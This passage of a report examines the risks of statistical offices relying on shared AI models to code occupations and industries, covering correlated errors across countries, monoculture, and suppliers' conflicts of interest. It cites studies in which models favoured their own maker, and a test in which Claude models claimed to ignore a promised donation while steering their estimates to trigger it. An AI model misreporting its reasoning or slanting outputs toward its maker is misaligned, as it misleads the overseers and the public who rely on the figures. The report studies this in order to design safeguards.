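The variance in the formula is the variation between coders the office might have hired. Once the office has chosen one, that coder's habits become a fixed bias in the published figure, and the usual margin of error leaves this bias out. An office with several clerks can at least estimate how much coders differ by giving them the same answers, as Sturgis did, but an office with a single model has no second coder to compare. Official statisticians have long considered coder effects worth evaluating. The US Census Bureau published a separate report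 on them after the 1960 census, Tepping and Bailar's *Effects of coders*, and *Measuring and Evaluating Error*, a US checklist for education statistics, includes estimates of coder variance.

Running the model twice does not help either. With its settings fixed, it should return nearly the same codes both times, so the variance between runs will be close to zero even if a fifth of the codes are wrong. *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture Simple Response Variance Then and Now* gives a similar warning about surveys that interview people twice. Measures of how much answers vary can hide errors that researchers can see when they estimate the probability of each misclassification.

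### Averages across countries

The same reasoning applies when many countries use one model, with countries in place of answers. Let *C* countries each publish a share with an error of variance σ², and let ρ now be the error correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average error has one term for each country and one for each pair:

[Cσ² + C(C − 1)ρσ²] / C² = σ²[1 + (C − 1)ρ] / C.

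With *N* unrelated measurements, the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measurements:

N = C / [1 + (C − 1)ρ].

The table shows how much averaging over the European Union's 27 member states, or over 100 countries, reduces measurement error.

| Error correlation ρ | 27 countries | 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 50.3 |
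| 0.1 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between countries' errors is 0.5, adding 73 more countries hardly improves the average. However many countries are included, the average can't be more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent measurements, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 2 measurements at a correlation of 0.5 and 10 at a correlation of 0.1.

Error here means the total error in a country's figure, including sampling error, which countries do not share. If the typical error from the common model is 1 percentage point and the typical error from everything else is 3 points, the correlation is 1²/(1² + 3²), or 0.1. If each country draws a bigger sample and this reduces the other errors to 1 point, the correlation rises to 0.5. Every country's figure and the average become more accurate, even though the effective number falls from 7.5 to 1.9.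 A low effective number therefore means that averaging improves little on a single country's figure, not that the average is inaccurate.

Whether a common model makes the average across countries worse depends on what it replaces. In an example that ignores sampling error, 27 offices code by hand, each is typically wrong by 3 points, and their errors are unrelated. The errors largely cancel, so the average is typically wrong by 3/√27, or about 0.6 points. If all 27 offices adopt a model that is typically wrong by 1 point, in the same direction everywhere, each country's figure becomes three times as accurate, but the typical error in the average rises from about 0.6 points to 1.

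This example assumes that the old errors were unrelated, but they may not have been. Clerks in different countries work from the same international list and struggle with the same vague answers. Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow's model similarly assumes that different interviewers' errors are unrelated, but Wiggins reports that the three saw room to relax this assumption, since interviewers can share a training class, supervisor or coding process that correlates their errors. If the correlation between the 27 offices' errors were just 0.1, the offices' average would typically have been wrong by 1.1 points, and the common model would be slightly better for the average as well as for each country.

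A critic of common models therefore needs evidence about clerks as well as models. The occupation indexes that Tijdens and Kaandorp compared disagree about many job titles, so some of the errors must differ between countries. But their comparison does not show how errors in national totals are related, and a correlation as low as 0.1 would be hard to rule out.

### Gaps between countries

People often use international statistics to compare countries rather than to average them. The comparability argument is that a bias of the same size everywhere drops out of the difference between two countries. Kish's work on interviewers gives this some support. Wiggins reports that comparisons between groups of respondents tend to show no interviewer effect, as one would expect if each interviewer shifted everyone's answers by the same amount. Wiggins also notes that few researchers have tested this.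 The comparability argument is also weaker for coding.

A coding model does not add a fixed amount to a share. As in the earlier manufacturing example, the bias depends on how many people there are to misplace. Let *p* be the true share of workers in a category. The model correctly includes a fraction *s* of them. It correctly excludes a fraction *t* of everyone else, so it wrongly includes 1 − *t* of them. The measured share is

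sp + (1 − t)(1 − p) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)p.

The first term on the right, 1 − *t*, is the same in every country, so it cancels when one country's share is subtracted from another's. The second term multiplies the true share, so it does not cancel.

A model with *s* = 0.80 and *t* = 0.95 would perform respectably, and its measured share would be 0.05 + 0.75*p*. Countries with true shares of 10%, 20% and 30% would publish 12.5%, 20% and 27.5%, so each 10-point gap between them would appear as 7.5 points.

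The model moves every share towards 20%, the one value at which its two kinds of mistake offset each other. Shares above 20% come out too low and shares below it too high, so the countries look more alike than they are. If only some countries had switched to the model, someone might mistake this effect for economic convergence.

An economist who plotted the measured share against national income would have trouble noticing the problem. If *s* and *t* are the same in every country, the countries stay in the right order and the correlation with income is unchanged, but the slope is a quarter too shallow.

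Countries can still be ranked correctly if *s* and *t* are the same in all of them, and an office that knew *s* and *t* could reverse the formula. But *s* and *t* are unlikely to be the same in every country, even with the same model. Rossow and colleagues' early tests in Zambia, where models placed a street seller of chicken in a fast-food chain, suggest why. Suppose that 30% of workers in each of two countries are in retail, mostly shop staff in one and mostly street sellers in the other. The model correctly classifies 90% of retail workers in the first and 60% in the second, and *t* is 0.95 in both. The first country will publish 30.5% and the second 21.5%, a gap of 9 points caused by the model, since their true retail shares are equal.

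Separate national systems often create false gaps too, but readers of international tables expect this because they know that definitions and methods vary. A note saying that all the countries used the same model would make a false gap look real.

It is hard to say how common such patterns are. Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug (2016) analysed US occupation descriptions that two people had coded, and wrote that researchers had paid too little attention to misclassification of open-ended answers.

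### Two lists with the same gaps

Statisticians also check figures by comparing independent sources. For example, a census office can estimate how many people it missed by making a second list of the population and counting how many people are on both lists. The US Census Bureau used such a method, the dual system estimator, for its 2000 census. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* (Spencer, 2000) sets out how to estimate the method's errors.

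The following example is constructed. A town has 1,000 inhabitants. The census finds 900 of them, and an independent second list also finds 900. Since the census has found 90% of the town, it should have found about 90% of the people on the second list, which is 810. The office doesn't know the true population, but it can work backwards from the overlap:

900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 990 different people, and the calculation correctly adds the ten whom both missed.

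Now let the two lists tend to miss the same people, so that 850 are on both. The office calculates

900 × 900 / 850 ≈ 953.

The lists together contain 950 people, so the office adds three when it should add 50. It also overestimates how complete each list is, and the overestimate grows as the lists share more gaps. Since 850 of the 900 people on the second list were in the census, the census seems to have found 94% of the town, although it found only 90%.

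A shared AI model could cause the same errors in a census and in the second list used to check it, even if different teams compile them. Suppose the census office has no good address register and uses a model to find buildings in satellite images. The model misses homes under trees and records closely packed shacks as a single roof. Enumerators visit the buildings on the resulting map. For the second list, a different team uses a new questionnaire but starts from a map that the same model produced from newer images. Both teams may work perfectly and still miss the same families. The office could protect the check by having the second team walk through a sample of areas and list every home it sees, but this costs more.

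ONS has two series of industry figures, one from households and another mainly from employers. A large difference between them is a sign that something needs investigating. If the same AI model assigned the industry codes in both, the two series might move closer together without either becoming more accurate.

### Shared components

The two-list example has a counterpart in research on machine learning. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that when many organisations use systems built from the same data or the same model, those systems will fail the same people more often. Its main example is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use similar screening programs.

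To measure this, they divide how often all the systems fail the same person by how often that would happen by chance. In the constructed town, each list misses 10% of people, so by chance 1% would be missing from both. In fact, 5% are missing from both, so the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean the failures are unrelated.

One of their experiments used records of 3.6 million people from US Census survey data. They trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version they trained all three models on the same people's records, and in the other they trained each on its own random sample. They ran similar tests on two other datasets. Sharing the training data generally led to more joint failures, though not in every case. The models were about equally accurate either way, so an office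 that looked only at accuracy could not have told the two versions apart.

The two versions became more alike as the training sets grew. This is expected, because two very large samples of the same population contain much the same information. The result is discouraging for statistical offices, because two developers who each collect most of the public internet may gain little independence by doing so separately.

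The experiments with foundation models had mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models that shared a foundation model, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader training kept the systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

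For text, they adapted one language model to four tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging film reviews. Failures overlapped most when the team left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, and less when the team retrained the model's own parameters for each task. This shows that the method of adaptation matters, but the experiment had no version without a shared model, so it does not show that sharing one increases the overlap.

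This evidence suggests that an office runs more risk if it sends answers to a rented model and takes back the codes than if it retrains a model on its own records. But the experiments used small models from before ChatGPT, and current models may behave differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found substantial overlap in the mistakes of newer models, including models from different firms.

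The argument about hiring only partly applies to statistics. An applicant who meets the same program at every employer may be shut out of work altogether. A respondent whose job gets the wrong code loses nothing directly, and almost nobody appears in the labour force surveys of two countries. The risk for statistics is that the model fails on the same kinds of answer everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated their ratio for groups, and in the US data it was close to 1 for racial groups, much lower than for individuals. That is mildly reassuring, but the study did not test occupations. A coding model classifies job descriptions, so it is more likely to fail on particular occupations than on racial groups.

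The ratio also doesn't measure the direction of a mistake. If one model miscodes a market trader as a manager and another as a cleaner, Bommasani and colleagues would count a joint failure, but the errors would not push the two countries' shares of managers in the same direction. An office would need to know which wrong code each model assigned.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when models can be kept from sharing the same failures. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, and training the model again on the same data may remove them. Others come from gaps in the data, and every model trained on that data is likely to make them. If an occupation accounts for one in 1,000 workers, a training set of 1,000 random workers has a 37% chance of including nobody in that occupation. With 5,000 workers, the chance falls below 1%. Only more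 data from places where the occupation exists can fill such a gap.

Cohen and colleagues prove their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers, not for language models. Still, the distinction suggests an advantage of the small French and Spanish programs, which were trained mostly on different records and so need not have the same gaps.

### Why every office might adopt the model anyway

Offices may use a common model even if it can make the combined figures worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why organisations might do this. In its theoretical model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order,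 and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either is on average better than the candidate ranked second in the same list. A firm that hires second then prefers an independent ranking to the next candidate in its rival's ranking. The second condition is that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it has a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to be left.

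The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. A firm whose rival uses it would rather rely on its own staff, because their judgments are independent of the algorithm's. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either, but its rival is now better at taking the best candidates first. Both firms are therefore worse off than when they both relied on staff. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to use it, and both are still worse off.

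The losses in their examples are mostly small. In a case with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total than without the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases, but also cases with no loss. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of modelling errors in rankings, independence has no value and the best available ranking is always the right choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

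The competition at the centre of this theorem is missing from official statistics. When the Spanish office codes a butcher correctly, the French office can still code its own butchers correctly. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a common coding model does harm, and the small losses in the hiring examples are no guide to how large any harm would be. Firms also gain nothing from ranking candidates in the same way, whereas countries that code jobs in the same way may become easier to compare, which is the main benefit of a common model for statisticians.

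The incentives are similar, though. In the earlier example with 27 countries, each office reduced its typical error from 3 points to 1, so no office had a reason to refuse. The loss fell on people who use the average, such as officials in Brussels or economists who study many countries at once. National offices answer to their own governments and users, who would see only an improvement.

Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses can continue at a low level without any sudden failure to draw attention to them. Statistical offices seem especially exposed to this because each would normally test a model on its own country's records, which measures the model's accuracy there but not how its errors relate to those in other countries. To measure that relationship, several offices would have to pool expert-coded records and analyse the errors together.

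## The case that suppliers have a conflict of interest

Statistical offices buy from the AI and cloud industries and also measure them. They publish how many businesses use AI, how it affects jobs and how many firms pay for cloud services, and investors, legislators and customers act on these figures. A firm that supplies tools for producing the figures therefore has a stake in the results, which is a conflict of interest even if the firm never tries to influence them.

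A supplier would prefer some figures to be high and others to be low. High productivity gains help to sell AI, while high job losses or electricity use invite regulation. Rapid adoption may please shareholders but alarm legislators, so it is not always obvious whether a bias would raise or lower a figure.

Ordinary mistakes by a shared model could make a figure too high or too low, but a model biased in favour of the AI industry would skew figures about AI in the same direction in every country that used it.

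### The official series that measure AI and cloud

The US figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and its earlier article (2025). The British figures come from the ONS, and the Irish figure comes from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). Eurostat's EU figures appear on the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, and in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026).

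| Subject | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | United States | 17% to 20% of businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| AI use | United Kingdom | About 35% of businesses with ten or more employees, June 2026 |
| AI use | European Union | 20.0% of enterprises, 2025 |
| AI and jobs | United States | Adopters most often reported no overall change in worker numbers, 2020 to 2022 |
| AI and jobs | United Kingdom | About half of businesses reported no effect on headcount, June 2026 |
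| Cloud use | European Union | 52.7% of enterprises paid for cloud services, 2025 |
| Cloud use | Ireland | 73% of enterprises paid for cloud services, 2025 |

Figures on AI spending are less developed. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) reports that a US business survey was due to ask about AI expenses for the first time in its 2025 round. ONS plans to develop separate accounts for AI by March 2027. It is considering how GDP should treat AI that firms use for free or build themselves, since neither has a market price. The decision will also affect measured productivity (output per hour of work).

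Price statisticians face a similar choice when a subscription costs the same as last year but the model has improved. They can treat the improvement as a price cut, which lowers measured inflation and raises measured output. Electricity statistics are also sensitive for cloud providers, because they need permission to build more data centres. Ireland publishes a yearly series on how much power data centres use.

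### Models that favour their maker or their industry

A coding model could be biased towards categories that suit its maker or the AI industry. No one appears to have tested a statistical office's coding model for this bias, but several teams have looked for it in other tasks.

The most direct test is *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026). They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI firms and asked 21 of the firms' models to discuss them, wording the request in 25 different ways. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then calculated how much more favourable each firm's models were to their own maker than to the other firms, adjusting for how bad each story was and how lenient each model was. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to the other firms.

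Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Each of these scores is very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. This is mildly reassuring for ONS, whose Survey Assist uses a Google model, although the experiment tested different versions.

At each of the four firms whose models showed an effect, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. The experiment also doesn't show whether the firms intended the effect. It could be a by-product of training on text that employees wrote about their own company, but a statistical office would have the same problem whether or not the effect was intended.

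In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, writing as a user who was considering putting money into a particular AI company. They changed only the company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

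Another of their experiments is closer to classification coding. They asked AI programming assistants to grade a file of texts that all came from one model but were labelled as the work of different models. Anthropic's assistant gave higher marks to texts labelled as an older Anthropic model's work than to those labelled as OpenAI's. OpenAI's assistant did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. Telling the assistants to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's but not from OpenAI's. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude, so the results can't be used to rank the firms.

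A model's account of its own reasoning is also a poor check for bias, as one test of Claude models showed. The user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and promised a donation to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. The models often wrote that they were ignoring the promised donation while revising their estimate until it fell on the side that would trigger it. A statistical office that asked a model to justify each classification code could get equally sincere-sounding explanations for biased codes.

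Bias in favour of the AI industry as a whole may matter more for statistics than bias in favour of one firm. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries from US Labor Department records. They matched 495 AI jobs with similar jobs outside AI and swapped the titles, leaving location, industry and other details unchanged. An AI title alone raised the estimated salary by about 10%. The actual difference between the matched jobs was 2.7%, so the models exaggerated a real premium. If a statistical office used such a model to fill in missing salaries, its figures would overstate pay for AI work.

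Other experiments found no favouritism. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), models graded plans for defending computer networks, and putting the grader's own name on another model's plan changed the score by 0.0 on average. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules for software versions, found that no model did significantly better on questions written by models from its own firm, and Gemini did about 14 points worse on such questions. The *SemVerBench* result is weaker counter-evidence because answering a question correctly is different from judging a firm fairly.

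Models can also favour a cloud provider that did not make them. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 programming requests and recorded which firms' services appeared in the code. Google's and Amazon's services appeared most often. For speech recognition, 98.6% of the programs from one DeepSeek model used Google's service. DeepSeek gains nothing from that, so the more likely cause is how often Google's services appear in the training text. These models are now old, but the experiment shows how an office that lets AI write its programs could become more dependent on one cloud provider without anyone deciding to.

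The best safeguard is to repeat these experiments on the office's own task. Staff can take a few hundred job descriptions, change only the employer's name or replace "AI" with "software" where the correct code would stay the same, and check whether the model's codes change. They can also remove employers' names from answers that don't need them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the company linked to whatever identity the researchers gave them, even a fictional one, so an office should also avoid telling a model what it is or who made it.

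### Who decides what counts as using AI

A supplier could influence a figure much more by helping to define it than by miscoding a few answers. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and asked about "any business function" instead. The measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the increase to businesses that used AI in areas such as marketing, administration and finance, which the old question had missed.

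The new question is arguably better, and there is no sign that a supplier asked for it. Ramp, which sells software for managing company expenses and publishes its own, much higher index of AI use, welcomed the change in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. But the article appeared after the change, and Ramp says the Bureau's reasons for it were much the same as Ramp's.

The episode does show how much an estimate can depend on a few words. Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from a survey of senior executives that counted many technologies, including robotics. In Britain, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees say they use AI, while 55% of workers say they use it for work or education. The British business survey also leaves out finance and insurance. A supplier that wanted a high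 or low number could argue for a different measure without asking anyone to falsify data.

Offices need suppliers' expertise when they write such definitions, and they already use suppliers' products in the work. Australia, for example, used ChatGPT to draft task descriptions for its occupation list. The UN's Principle 2 leaves the decision with the office. To make that more than a formality, the office can publish what each firm proposed and explain why it accepted or rejected each proposal. When it changes a question, it can keep asking half the sample the old version for a few rounds, so users can see how much of the rise comes from the wording.

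### Early sight of market-moving figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes jobs and inflation figures that move financial markets, so anyone who knew them an hour early could make money by trading. When a statistical office calculates its figures on a rented cloud, the results exist on the provider's machines before the public sees them. The provider could read them if it also held the encryption keys, as Google does for Statistics Norway.

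This risk comes from the cloud, and changing the coding model would not reduce it. A firm that supplies only the model sees individual answers and the codes the model returns. To work out the published total, the firm would also need the survey weights and the rest of each person's record. It might still get a rough idea of a large change if its model coded the whole survey.

No cloud provider or member of its staff is known to have exploited an unpublished official figure. A large provider that did so for a trading profit would risk losing all its government business, so a dishonest employee is the more realistic danger.

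The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 covers only part of the problem. It makes it a crime to disclose information that identifies a business, as ONS explains in a reply to a freedom-of-information request, but a national unemployment rate doesn't identify anyone. Contracts, access logs and the laws against insider trading have to protect the rate instead. ONS ended ministers' routine early access to its figures in 2017, and it would be odd to allow a supplier's engineers that access. An office can reduce the risk by holding its own keys, or by keeping the weights on its own machines and doing the final calculation there. The second option needs little computing power.

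### Usage data that only suppliers hold

Adoption surveys show how many businesses use cloud services but, according to an OECD paper on cloud computing, not how much they use them or what they spend. ONS has begun to ask businesses how extensively they use AI, but larger businesses in particular often don't know. Suppliers have a record of every request and payment, so they can decide which questions about AI a statistical office is able to answer.

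Acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) that "the government does not have the data". He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have agreed to share theirs. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* lists 41 founding partners, which also include Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia.

Sonderling has promised to publish the findings, but the hub's page gives no terms for the data, such as who chooses the measures, whether officials can check the underlying records, or how long a company must keep supplying data. The agreements are with the department, and it is unclear whether its statistical agency, BLS, will use the data in any regular series.

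Australia has published the text of a similar arrangement, a memorandum that its industry department signed with Anthropic on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026). The government and Anthropic will use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's analysis of how people use Claude, to study AI's effect on productivity and the economy. Anthropic says it will share data from the index. The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing. It doesn't mention the Australian Bureau of Statistics or include terms on data quality or verification.

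Voluntary data can mislead even when every number is correct. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies with sensitive workforce effects may decline to take part. Suppose that 20 of 100 employers have cut jobs because of AI. If a quarter of those 20 and three quarters of the other 80 share their data, the government will hear from 5 employers that cut jobs and 60 that did not. It will conclude that about 8% of employers cut jobs, when the true share is 20%.

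Congress is considering both voluntary and compulsory reporting. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the voluntary version, the Workforce Transparency Act, according to *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A separate bill would require companies to report layoffs, hiring and retraining that are substantially due to AI. The firms' support for the first bill may be sincere, but companies that wanted to choose what they disclose would probably support it too.

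Controlling how offices obtain suppliers' data is a better safeguard than refusing the data, which would leave offices knowing less. Goldschlag wants more agreements between AI developers and statistical agencies. He proposes that developers provide lists of their business customers, which agencies would match to their own confidential records. An agency could then calculate the results itself instead of relying on a finished index for which the supplier chose the definitions and did the calculations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* similarly calls for agreed standards for anonymised usage data.

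Offices also need a data series that no supplier can withdraw. Goldschlag notes that a company may stop publishing its statistics whenever they are no longer profitable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three questions about AI to the monthly US household survey, which covers about 60,000 households and is used to calculate the unemployment rate. If the suppliers' data and the survey then moved in different directions, statisticians would know to investigate.

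### Reluctance to offend a supplier

A statistical office that relies on a firm's cloud, model and usage data has reasons to stay on good terms with it. Staff might postpone a study that could embarrass the firm, or choose whichever of two defensible definitions favors it, without the firm asking them to. This form of influence is the hardest to prove, because a study that never starts leaves no record.

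The evidence that suppliers have a conflict of interest is thin. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that the US and increasingly the UK now deal with AI firms as customers and business partners, and have become less willing to regulate them. It does not discuss statistical offices. The recent record of ONS is evidence against the case, because ONS buys cloud services from Google and Amazon yet has published findings that do not help to sell AI. It describes British businesses' adoption of AI as relatively shallow and reports that only 10% of those using AI use it extensively.

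A supplier can put pressure on a statistical office by threatening to raise prices or end a data agreement, though the threat is weaker if the office has another supplier ready. The best-known recent attack on a statistical office's independence came from a government, which, unlike a supplier, can dismiss a chief statistician. In 2025 President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the figures.

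Most of the safeguards against this conflict of interest already exist to protect statistics from political pressure. An office that announces its release dates and methods in advance can't easily delay an awkward figure. An office can also separate the staff who negotiate with suppliers from those who produce statistics on AI.

### Chatbots that pass on official figures

Suppliers can influence what the public learns even when the published figure is right. People increasingly ask a chatbot for a statistic instead of visiting the statistical office's website, and the leading chatbots come from some of the firms that sell to these offices. The OECD wrote in 2026 that a chatbot's answer can omit details such as the period the statistic refers to, a note about a revision and the name of the office that produced it.

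AI statistics can mislead when a note about how they were measured is left out. For example, a chatbot that compared the Census Bureau's 10% figure for AI use in autumn 2025 with its 17% figure for that winter, without mentioning that the survey question's wording had changed, would report a surge that did not happen.

The OECD cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned the retraction. A model might similarly repeat an official figure after a statistical office has corrected it. Chatbots that search the web before answering may do better, but they depend on how clearly the source presents the correction.

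This is mostly a problem of lost context, and it affects figures on birth rates as much as figures on AI. A conflict of interest arises when the figure concerns the chatbot's maker. Finke and Casper's results suggest that some models would use kinder wording in that case, but their study used news stories. There is no known test of whether chatbots misreport official statistics in their makers' favour.

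The OECD wants statistical offices to act as stewards of the whole chain from producer to user. They would publish figures and their notes together in machine-readable form, and monitor how AI systems restate the figures. An office could put the same questions to the main chatbots after each release and publish their mistakes. It has no power to correct these mistakes, so this safeguard depends on the cooperation of the firms that run the chatbots. The OECD also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots will raise or lower trust in official statistics.

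### Why motive may not lead to distortion

No supplier is known to have distorted an official figure in its own favour, but a small distortion would be hard to notice. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect partiality that no user would see in a single conversation.

Suppliers also have less opportunity to influence the statistics than the list of series suggests. The main surveys on AI use ask businesses to choose from fixed answers, so there is no free text for a language model to code. A model has more influence on occupation and industry figures, but its developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and doesn't know which of its outputs will decide a published total. Any change to the model large enough to move a national figure would probably show up in its other uses too.

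This argument is stronger for large categories than for small ones. If 1% of workers have AI-related jobs and the model wrongly adds one in every 1,000 other workers, the published share will be about 1.1%. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, but the AI workforce would look a tenth larger than it is. Many of the figures that interest AI firms concern small, new categories, so an office should check these categories separately.

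The reply is less convincing for definitions and usage data. A supplier can affect the result openly and legally by arguing for one measure or declining to share another. Confidentiality law and access controls don't address this, because it requires no unauthorized access.

### Auditors and credit-rating agencies

Financial regulators have dealt with similar conflicts. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and many auditors also used to sell those companies consulting services. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of listed US companies from selling most such services to the companies they audit. The rule applies whether or not the services have affected an audit. By the same reasoning, a statistical office could limit a supplier's role in statistics about that supplier's industry without waiting for evidence of a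 distorted figure.

The comparison with auditors fails because the payment arrangements differ. An auditor may go easy on a company that pays its fees, but a statistical office pays its supplier, so the supplier has a reason to please the office. The office comes under pressure only if it would find it difficult to leave the supplier or if it needs the supplier's data. An auditor also signs a verdict on the accounts, whereas a supplier provides a tool and the office remains responsible for the figure.

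Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. Issuers could approach several agencies and choose the most generous. Investors around the world relied on the same few agencies, and if many statistical offices shared a coding model, they would similarly rely on the same supplier.

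Unlike a borrower choosing a rating agency, an AI firm can't choose a statistical office that will report higher adoption. A supplier that took the risk of distorting the adoption figure would also share the gain with its rivals, because a flattering figure benefits every firm in the industry, whereas a credit rating benefits one borrower. The comparison fits usage data better, because there the firm supplies information about itself, as a borrower does to a rating agency.

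Disclosure is the easiest of the financial rules to copy. Listed American companies must report what they pay their auditors for audits and for other work. A statistical office could attach a similar note to each figure on AI or cloud services, naming the firms that supplied the model, the hosting or the data.

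## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An office that does not want to depend on one model could have models from two firms code the same answers and send every disagreement to a clerk. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If both put a street seller in the same wrong industry, no clerk looks at the record.

Two models can fail on the same answers without giving them the same wrong code, so researchers have to measure the two kinds of overlap separately.

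### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The leaderboard on the AI platform Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For the third set, the researchers asked 20 models from five firms to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves.

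Two good models will agree on most exam questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because HELM questions have three wrong options and most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Résumé ratings have no list of wrong options, so the team instead measured the correlation between the models' differences from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different firms, it was about 0.65.

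Models from different firms gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than comparable models from the same firm. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a firm. According to the team's regression, two models of average accuracy from different firms gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average. An office that buys the best model from each of two firms may therefore get less independence than it expects.

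One pair of models, from Google and a smaller firm called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A statistical office that contracted with both firms would have had hardly any protection against shared errors.

The models in this study are now several generations old. A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), gives no sign that models have become less alike, although it used different questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often favored a wrong one.

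### Hard questions and the meaning of independence

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such figures depend on what the analyst expects unrelated models to do. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method. The main problem is that some questions are harder than others.

In a hypothetical example, two models code 1,000 job descriptions, half of them clear and half vague. Each model miscodes 10% of the clear descriptions and 50% of the vague ones. Within each half, one model's mistakes are independent of the other's.

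| Descriptions | Number | Wrong in each model | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Vague | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 130 |

If the two models' mistakes were independent, and each model was wrong 30% of the time, they would be expected to share 90 mistakes (0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000). They shared 130, which is an error correlation of 0.19. The vague descriptions account for all 40 of the extra shared mistakes, but an analyst who didn't know this might conclude that the models had a common fault.

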